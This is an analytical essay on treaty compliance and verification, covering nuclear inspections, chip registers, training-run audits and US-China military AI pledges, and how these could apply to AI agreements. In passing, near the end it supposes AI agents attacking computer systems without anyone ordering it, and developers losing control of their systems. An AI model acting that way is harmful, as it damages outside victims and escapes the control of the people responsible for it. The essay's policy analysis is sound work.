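A party that promises only what it already intended to do will comply perfectly, but the promise will not have changed its behavior. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom made this argument in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (1996) against what they called the managerial school. Members of that school, including the lawyers Abram Chayes and Antonia Chayes, had observed that states mostly comply with treaties although hardly anyone enforces them. These scholars concluded that breaches come mainly from unclear texts, weak administrations and changing circumstances, and that help and discussion work better than punishment.

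Downs and his co-authors replied that states choose their treaties, so a high rate of compliance may only mean that they avoid promises they would be tempted to break. They illustrated this with a story about a school board member who wants to know whether cuts to music teaching have done any harm. She counts the wrong notes at concerts in her own district and in one that made no cuts, finds equally few, and decides that rehearsals are a waste of money. But the orchestra that rehearses less may have switched to easier pieces.

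The depth of cooperation in a treaty is how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. In one model, two countries each charge tariffs of 100% and agree to cut them. As the agreed cut gets larger, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the deal, so deeper deals need harsher penalties. The threat of suspending the deal for two periods is enough to protect a cut of 5%, but even the threat of ending it permanently cannot protect a cut of more than about 37%.

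Arms control and trade offer some evidence that agreements need stronger enforcement when they require more sacrifice. The second Strategic Arms Limitation treaty, SALT II, let each superpower increase its land-based missiles with multiple warheads by 40% by 1985, and total nuclear weapons could grow by 50% to 70%, so complying required little sacrifice. When governments agreed on deeper cuts in trade barriers in the 1990s, they also made retaliation much easier to authorize.

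In the table, depth also differs between parties to the same promise. The Biological Weapons Convention and the 2015 pledge required far more of one side than of the other. A compliance rate averaged over all parties can therefore be high even if the only party that had something to give up is cheating.

The managerial school answered that retaliation burdens the party that retaliates, may hit parties that have complied, and can set off a cycle of reprisals. Its members also held that likely discovery can deter by itself, because a party that expects to be found out expects to gain less. Downs and colleagues respond with the example of the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty. They report that two American aircraft carriers, limited to 33,000 tons, came closer to 36,000, and that a Japanese and an Italian cruiser each exceeded their announced size by about 20%. Unclear wording or weak administration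 can hardly explain these excesses. (They also count the battleship *Yamato*, but Japan laid it down after leaving the treaty.) Spies can count warships much more easily than they can determine their tonnage, and the historian Robert Kaufman, whom Downs and colleagues cite, found that the United States missed most of Japan's violations. This weakens Coe and Vaynman's claim that espionage could reliably check the interwar limits.

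Another answer is that some deep treaties have worked without provisions for enforcement. Downs and his co-authors concede that the INF Treaty and START made deep cuts. They discount both because the Soviet political system was collapsing, which makes earlier Soviet behaviour a poor guide to what the country would have done without a treaty. This is reasonable for START, signed in 1991, but less convincing for the INF Treaty, signed in 1987.

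Later researchers tested whether making a promise itself changed what governments did. In 2000 the political scientist Beth Simmons found that governments that had promised the International Monetary Fund not to restrict payments for trade restricted them less often than governments that had not. Jana von Stein objected in 2005 that governments tended to make the promise when they were already keeping its terms, and that most of the effect disappeared once she accounted for this. Simmons and Daniel Hopkins then compared governments that had looked alike before some of them made the promise, and still found an effect.

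The selection argument is a strong reason not to infer much from compliance alone, but it does not show that promises are useless. The 1991 pledges illustrate both points, since they covered many obsolete weapons but probably still made the cuts faster and broader.

### Agreements that had inspectors

If unverified pledges fail because they lack inspectors, agreements with inspectors should do better, and in the nuclear field they mostly have. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) reviewed three groups of agreements: those against the spread of nuclear weapons, limits on American and Soviet arsenals, and test bans. Weaker, earlier verification systems did fail, but the strongest widely used system in each group has had no known major failure and caught the few serious violations known to have been attempted.

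Iraq is the main failure. As a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, it had to open its declared nuclear facilities to the IAEA, whose inspectors regularly visited the research centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. During the 1980s Iraq ran a secret weapons programme, partly in undeclared buildings on the same site. Inspectors uncovered it only after Iraq lost the 1991 Gulf War. Until then, they had been checking whether nuclear material was being diverted from known facilities and had little power to search for hidden ones.

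Inspections seem to have been good at detecting diversion from declared sites. The IAEA aims for a 90% to 95% chance of detecting a diversion of the most sensitive material, and Baker finds no case in which a state tried to divert a significant quantity from a facility under comprehensive safeguards. Iraq came close when, after invading Kuwait, it planned to extract bomb material from safeguarded reactor fuel. On the whole, good inspections of declared sites seem to have pushed cheating into undeclared ones.

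After Iraq, the IAEA adopted the Additional Protocol, an agreement that lets inspectors visit undeclared places. The agency still learns about suspicious sites mainly from national intelligence agencies. Baker notes that the new system is nearly untested, with Iran the one known case of a state pursuing a weapon under it. Downs and his co-authors' argument applies here too. A government that plans to cheat has good reason to refuse the stronger inspections, so the clean record may partly reflect which states accepted them.

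The wider record is harder to dismiss as selection, because it includes states that wanted the weapons they had promised not to acquire. Baker cites a count of seven states that pursued nuclear weapons while party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, none of which acquired one while still a party. But inspections were not the only reason, since war ended Iraq's programme and an Israeli air strike destroyed Syria's reactor. North Korea announced its withdrawal before it tested a weapon.

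The INF Treaty is a clearer case of detection failing to secure compliance. Its inspections ended in 2001, long after the banned missiles had been destroyed, and the United States then relied on its own intelligence. Scharre and Lamberth report that Russia's tests of forbidden missiles came to light in 2012. The United States formally accused Russia in 2014, but Russia did not return to compliance, and the treaty ended in 2019. Russia had complained since 2007 that the treaty left China free to build such missiles, and some American strategists had the same worry. By the end, both parties had reasons to leave that better inspections would not have removed.

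New START shows that inspectors help each side confirm the other's compliance when both still want the limits. Inspectors counted the warheads on individual missiles, which satellites cannot do. The United States and Russia carried out 328 inspections before these stopped in 2020. In January 2025 the State Department reported that Russia might have slightly exceeded the warhead limit during parts of 2024. Losing the inspections led to no proven violation, but it left the United States unable to confirm that Russia was complying.

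Oil shipping suggests that choosing what to inspect can matter as much as the inspections themselves. From 1954 governments limited how much oil tankers could discharge at sea, but according to Downs and his co-authors, tankers discharged three to thirty times the limit. In 1978 governments began to require separate tanks for ballast water, so that it no longer mixed with oil. Inspectors could see the tanks in port and detain a ship without the right certificate, which cost its operator about $20,000 a day. Compliance became almost perfect. The new rule made breaches both easier to see and more expensive, so it is impossible to say which change improved compliance more.

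### Two other lists of conditions

Scharre and Lamberth sort the conditions for successful arms control into desirability and feasibility. States find a ban desirable when a weapon seems horrible and has little military value. A ban is feasible when the rule is clear, states can follow it and see whether others do, and only a few states need to agree. They argue that military value matters most, which fits the table well. The table also fits their view that legal status hardly matters, since the Soviet Union broke a treaty while both superpowers largely kept the promises their presidents made on television.

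The table gives less support to two of their other conditions, that few parties are needed and that the weapon is seen as horrific. India's promise, the 1958 moratorium and the 2015 pledge each needed few parties, but none lasted as the other side had hoped. The biologists asked scientists everywhere to pause, and apparently they did. The ban on biological weapons was broken despite the horror they inspire. Scharre and Lamberth count that ban among the most successful agreements, with some exceptions. This is defensible if success means that most states have no such weapons, but one exception was a superpower that ran the largest programme in the world.

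Bidgood and Revill ask when one state's initiative persuades others to respond, so they disagree with the table partly because they are measuring something else. They reasonably credit Nixon's renunciation with building momentum for the Biological Weapons Convention, but the Soviet Union violated that treaty from its first day. They also conclude that a rival will read an initiative correctly only if some trust already exists. The 1958 moratorium fits this conclusion poorly, because it began in the same month that Khrushchev issued an ultimatum over Berlin. They acknowledge that their evidence is limited to three initiatives by the two superpowers.

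They find that initiatives may be more viable once weapons development has levelled off, which fits the self-interest explanation. Their advice to choose steps that require sacrifice and are hard to reverse seems to contradict that explanation, since states mostly gave up little under the pledges that held. Both can be true if the sacrifice comes at the start. A state that destroys its weapons has to rebuild them before it can cheat, whereas one that stores them can bring them back.

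A newer pledge allows a fairer test because its outcome is not yet known. In 2022 the United States promised not to test missiles that destroy satellites, and Sarah Erickson, in an annex to Bidgood and Revill's study, reports that 54 companies in 17 countries have endorsed such commitments. The forbidden act is clearly defined and leaves debris that others can track, and the United States had already shown in 2008 that it could hit a satellite. The older cases suggest that this pledge will hold until the United States sees a new military reason to test, and that if it then fails, it will fail openly.

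## How far the lessons apply to AI

Outsiders can track the debris of a destroyed satellite, but most AI pledges concern work done on computers, where permitted and forbidden uses often look the same. Companies and armed forces also use AI for many purposes. AI is therefore low on distinguishability and high on integration, which puts it in the same cell of the earlier grid as cyber weapons. But a pledge usually covers only one part of AI, and some parts are much easier to check than others.

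### What an outsider can observe today

| Part of AI | What shows from outside | What stays hidden | Closest historical case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chips and data centres | Large buildings, power lines, cooling equipment | Who uses the chips, and for what | Plants that enrich uranium |
| Training runs | At most, heavy use of electricity | What the model is learning | Small underground nuclear tests |
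| Model weights | Nothing, unless someone releases or leaks them | How many copies exist, and where | Stocks of dangerous microbes |
| Internal use of models | Damage to outside victims | Almost everything else | Soviet biological weapons institutes |
| Safety effort | Published research, job advertisements | Computing power and staff time | Responsible Care |

Advanced AI chips resemble enriched uranium in being scarce, hard to make and necessary for the activity that worries people. Data centres are similarly ambiguous, since the same one can train a model, answer customers' questions or run a weapons simulation. A chip's location also does not show who is using it. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened its rules on overseas data centres where Chinese companies can rent computing power, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve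 humans, Bessent says*.

Weights are much harder to track than chips. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on a portable drive. A promise to delete a model is about as hard to check as a promise to destroy every vial of a microbe, because one hidden copy is enough to restore either.

Internal use of an AI model leaves outside evidence mainly when something goes wrong. The break-in at Hugging Face had a victim that could investigate, as did Chinese hackers' thefts from companies. If a developer used an untested model to design its successor, perhaps only its employees would know. Safety effort is also hidden, because AI companies don't have to report how much computing power they use for safety research, whereas American chemical plants had to report their toxic emissions to the government.

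The wording of a rule also affects how hard it is to check. Inspectors can check a cap on the number of chips at a site just by counting them. To check a ban on training models for cyberattacks, they have to examine code and data and judge what a model is for.

### Counting chips and watching data centres

In the usual proposal for counting chips, manufacturers record the serial number of every advanced chip and owners report each sale or move. Inspectors then visit declared sites and ask to see a random sample, which can be small. If an owner declared 100,000 chips but had secretly moved 1,000 of them elsewhere, checking 300 at random would give a 95% chance of discovering that at least one was missing.

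Sampling from a register cannot find chips that were never entered in it. Iraq kept part of its nuclear programme in undeclared buildings, and an AI developer could hide smuggled chips the same way. American officials are investigating one suspected case of chip smuggling, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. A register started now would also have a poor record of older chips, much as outsiders never knew how many tactical warheads the Soviet Union had in 1991.

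A chip can help prove its location. A trusted server sends it a random number, the chip signs the number with a secret key, and the server times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a round trip of four milliseconds puts the chip within 600 kilometres of the server. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, had built location software by the end of 2025, but customers could choose whether to install it.

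Data centres are easier to find than individual chips. Analysts can use satellite images and planning documents to estimate a site's power supply, then divide by the power each chip needs. At 1.5 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, a 300-megawatt site could hold 200,000 chips. If each chip needs one kilowatt, the estimate rises to 300,000, and if each needs two, it falls to 150,000. Such estimates are good enough for noticing a huge new site but too rough for enforcing a precise limit. A developer could also spread its chips over several smaller sites.

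### Confirming what a training run did

Baker builds on a proposal by the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit for checking how a developer trained a model. It has four main steps:

1. During training, the chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model's weights, or a digital fingerprint of them.
2. The developer keeps a full record of the run, including the code, the data and intermediate versions of the model.
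3. Inspectors collect snapshots from a sample of chips and ask the developer to match each one to a recorded run.
4. The inspectors repeat parts of the run from the record and check that they get the same weights.

The last step need not take much computing power. If a run has 10,000 segments and the developer has falsified 100, repeating 300 segments chosen at random gives about a 95% chance of catching at least one of the falsified ones. This would take 3% of the computing power of the original run.

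Some technical problems remain. The same calculation can give slightly different results on different chips, so inspectors have to allow a margin of error, and a cheating developer might hide changes within it. Models also increasingly learn by trial and error with outside software, and inspectors could repeat that training only if the developer had recorded how the software responded. Inspectors would also need the developer's data and weights, which are its most valuable secrets. One solution is to repeat segments of the training on a sealed computer that both sides trust and that reports only whether the results match. No such system is known to have withstood a state determined to defeat it.

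Even a complete record of a training run would not show whether the model is dangerous. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) describe how INF Treaty inspectors measured neutrons to tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same, a physical test that experts on both sides could accept. They argue that AI has no comparable test for harmful behaviour, and that methods for interpreting a model's inner workings are too immature to settle a dispute. Their objection is convincing for rules about what a model might do, but it matters much less for a limit on chips or electricity, which inspectors can measure.

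### Inspectors and whistleblowers

Even automatic checks would require people on site, because an owner could tamper with the chips that produce the records. Baker estimates that inspections of large data centres would be about as expensive and disruptive as nuclear inspections, or less so. The estimate is rough, and it assumes that developers cannot do the same work on ordinary consumer chips.

Inspectors have to know where to look, and employees can sometimes tell them. Suppose 50 people know about a breach and each has an independent 2% chance of reporting it in a given year. The chance that at least one does is about 64%. If only five people know, it falls to about 10%. A violator can therefore protect itself by telling fewer people, as the Soviet Union did in its biological weapons programme.

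Legal protection can make each person more likely to speak up. California's law on frontier AI protects employees responsible for managing serious risks if they report a catastrophic danger. But an engineer in a Chinese military laboratory would risk far more by speaking up, so whistleblowers are probably a better check on American companies than on rival governments.

### What is ready and what is not

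Satellite monitoring, chip registers, site visits and protection for whistleblowers need little new technology, though most need new laws or agreements. Checking a training run without exposing its secrets needs much more research. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent approaches. One uses security features built into chips, two use separate monitoring devices, and three rely on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. Baker and colleagues conclude that states could eventually verify compliance with rules on large-scale AI, but that many of the necessary technologies still need to be built or tested against attack.

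Fujimoto and Benz are more pessimistic about the near term. They suggest that it may be too early for AI arms control because governments are still working out what they want from military AI. For now, they favour confidence-building measures, which aim to reduce risk by making each side's activities more transparent without limiting them.

New chip features would be slow to take effect even if the engineering went well. Suppose designers need two years to put them into a new generation of chips, and the world's AI computing power doubles every year. Two years after the new chips went on sale, and four years after design began, they would provide three-quarters of the total. The unmonitored quarter would still equal all the AI computing power in the world when the new chips first went on sale. Monitoring devices attached to existing chips could help close that gap sooner, if someone can make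 them secure.

### Could AI become as checkable as nuclear arms?

Baker argued in 2023 that, with enough preparation, the foreseeable problems of verifying rules on large-scale AI training would be no worse than problems that nuclear inspectors had already overcome. States might worry about revealing where their data centres are, for instance, but nearly all have disclosed their nuclear energy sites, and the superpowers told each other where they kept nuclear weapons.

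He recommends that engineers develop affordable ways to check chips without exposing secrets, and that governments set up a limited inspection system early and expand it later. The strongest nuclear inspection systems all grew out of weaker ones. International inspectors started with research reactors and later covered all of a country's nuclear facilities, and the superpowers inspected intermediate-range missiles before long-range ones.

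This is a persuasive reason to start preparing, but the claim is conditional. Baker considers only training that needs large numbers of specialized chips, and he recognizes that states may be less willing to pay for AI inspections than for nuclear ones. His argument also doesn't cover already stolen weights or finished models run on a few machines.

The first objection to his argument is that training a model to a given level of performance takes less and less computing power. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that the amount needed halves about every eight months. At that rate, a model that takes 100,000 chips to train today could be matched with 12,500 in two years and about 1,600 in four. An inspection system that covered only sites with more than 10,000 chips would soon miss it. Inspectors could lower the threshold, but they would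 then have to visit many more sites that do ordinary business. Counting chips may therefore delay the spread of a dangerous ability without stopping it, though a delay would still give others time to prepare defences.

A government might fear that monitoring equipment, like inspectors, would expose its secrets, because a rival could have hidden a back door in it. In July 2025 Chinese regulators questioned Nvidia about alleged back doors in one of its chips, and the company denied there were any. The Straits Times reports that China is also developing its own chips and ordering few of the American ones it is allowed to buy. Security features in American chips would not cover the Chinese ones, so manufacturers in both countries would have to take part.

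The speed of AI development may be harder to deal with. The START treaty took about nine years to negotiate, and a frontier model can be out of date within a year. An agreement could let a technical body update its thresholds, but governments would have to trust that body with decisions about their most important industry. Baker's idea of starting with a small system makes the most sense here, because inspectors could learn the work before governments agree on what to limit.

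### Governments' promises about military AI

In February 2023 the United States launched a political declaration on the responsible military use of AI. More than 50 states have endorsed it, though not China or Russia. The endorsing states promise to test their military AI, to have senior officials oversee the most consequential uses, and to be able to switch off systems that behave in unintended ways. The declaration has no inspectors, and each state decides how to carry it out. An early version also called for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the version states endorsed in November 2023 omitted this.

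In Peru in November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the need for humans to control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Outsiders cannot inspect either country's nuclear command system, so they cannot check whether the promise is kept. Both countries will probably keep it, because neither leader had much reason to hand the decision to a machine. Keeping it would therefore be weak evidence that they would give up something they wanted.

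In September 2026 the US and Chinese governments held AI talks as part of their trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). Later that month, Trump and Xi agreed in Washington to continue the dialogue and to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. InfoCom, a Greek technology site, noted that the White House gave no date for opening the channel and that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to disclose.

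In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says the channel would require both countries first to make their AI companies report serious incidents, and then to agree on when to notify each other. He suggests that one trigger could be an AI agent breaking into computers in either country. This would be a sensible place to start because the victim could often detect a break-in even if the other government did not report it. But a victim may struggle to tell an accident from a deliberate attack, and a government that reports an accident has to admit that it, or one of its companies, lost control.

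Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the two sides also expected to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Such exchanges may build trust, but they do not limit what either side can do. United Daily News, a Taiwanese newspaper, reported that the next round of talks would take place on 27 November, but it is unclear whether it did.

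Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included the promise. (SI stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI.) The same day, by contrast, the two presidents and Vladimir Putin issued a joint declaration that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", according to News' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026). In the Chinese account, Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi said more broadly that AI should always remain under human control.

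The Shenzhen promise is much more demanding than the nuclear one, because speed is a large part of military AI's appeal. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's army wants AI to decide faster than its opponents, and other armies have the same incentive. Neither government has explained what counts as a major operation or how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. A commander who approves a machine's list of targets after a few seconds would arguably keep to the wording of the promise but defeat its purpose. The presidents could at least put the promise in writing at the G20 summit in Miami in December, where they are next expected to meet, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

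### Where the arms-control comparison breaks down

Fujimoto and Benz use nuclear arms control as their main guide, but they report three differences between AI and nuclear weapons that Henry Kissinger and the political scientist Graham Allison identified in 2023. Private companies lead the development of AI, whereas governments led that of nuclear weapons. AI is digital and needs less physical infrastructure. It also advances much faster.

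The first difference, that private companies develop AI, is real but manageable. The Chemical Weapons Convention already sends international inspectors into private factories, and a government can require companies to admit them. The second, that AI leaves little physical to inspect, is only partly right, since the most advanced models still depend on enormous data centres. It applies much better to finished models, which people can copy far more easily than warheads, and warhead inspectors have never had to deal with that problem.

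Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject the comparison more thoroughly. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet and argue that governments cannot effectively stop it from spreading. They add that confining it to a few trusted developers would create single points of failure, and that governments should instead make society more resilient, for example by improving cyber defences. This is a serious objection to treaties that try to keep AI out of most people's hands. It has less force against checking a company's promise about its own conduct, because that does not require keeping AI from anyone else.

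AI agents also complicate the idea of a violation, because an agent can attack a computer system without anyone having ordered it to. In the historical cases, a person usually decided to break the promise, and the threat of punishment could influence that decision. When nobody makes that decision, punishment can work only by making the developer more careful beforehand, so the gain from cheating, G in the earlier model, is often the money and time a company saves by skipping precautions. Some of these breaches will resemble industrial accidents more than secret weapons programmes, so the chemical industry's record is at least as useful a guide as the nuclear one.

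### Rewriting a pledge so that others can check it

OpenAI's 2023 promise of a fifth of its computing power for safety research was too vague for outsiders to check. A checkable version might read:

> In every quarter of 2027 and 2028, we will use at least 20% of our AI chip-hours for the safety research projects on our public list, which excludes work on products already on sale. An outside auditor that we do not choose will examine our usage logs and publish the percentage within 45 days of each quarter's end, without needing our approval. If we fall short, we will forfeit twice the market price of the missing chip-hours from a deposit that an independent trustee already holds.

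A chip-hour is one chip running for one hour. If the company used a billion chip-hours in a quarter, it would have to devote 200 million to safety research. Suppose it devoted only 150 million and the market price was $2 per chip-hour. It would save $100 million but risk losing $200 million, so the penalty would deter it as long as the auditor had a better than even chance of exposing the shortfall. If the chips were worth more to the company than the market price, the penalty would have to be higher.

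The auditor could compare the usage logs with electricity bills and chip purchases, which would make large falsifications hard. The deposit addresses part of the problem Iklé raised, because nobody would have to make a new sacrifice to punish the company. The public list would cause the most arguments, since research that makes a model safer often makes it more useful too. The auditor could confirm that the chips had run the listed projects, but could not confirm that the projects were worthwhile.
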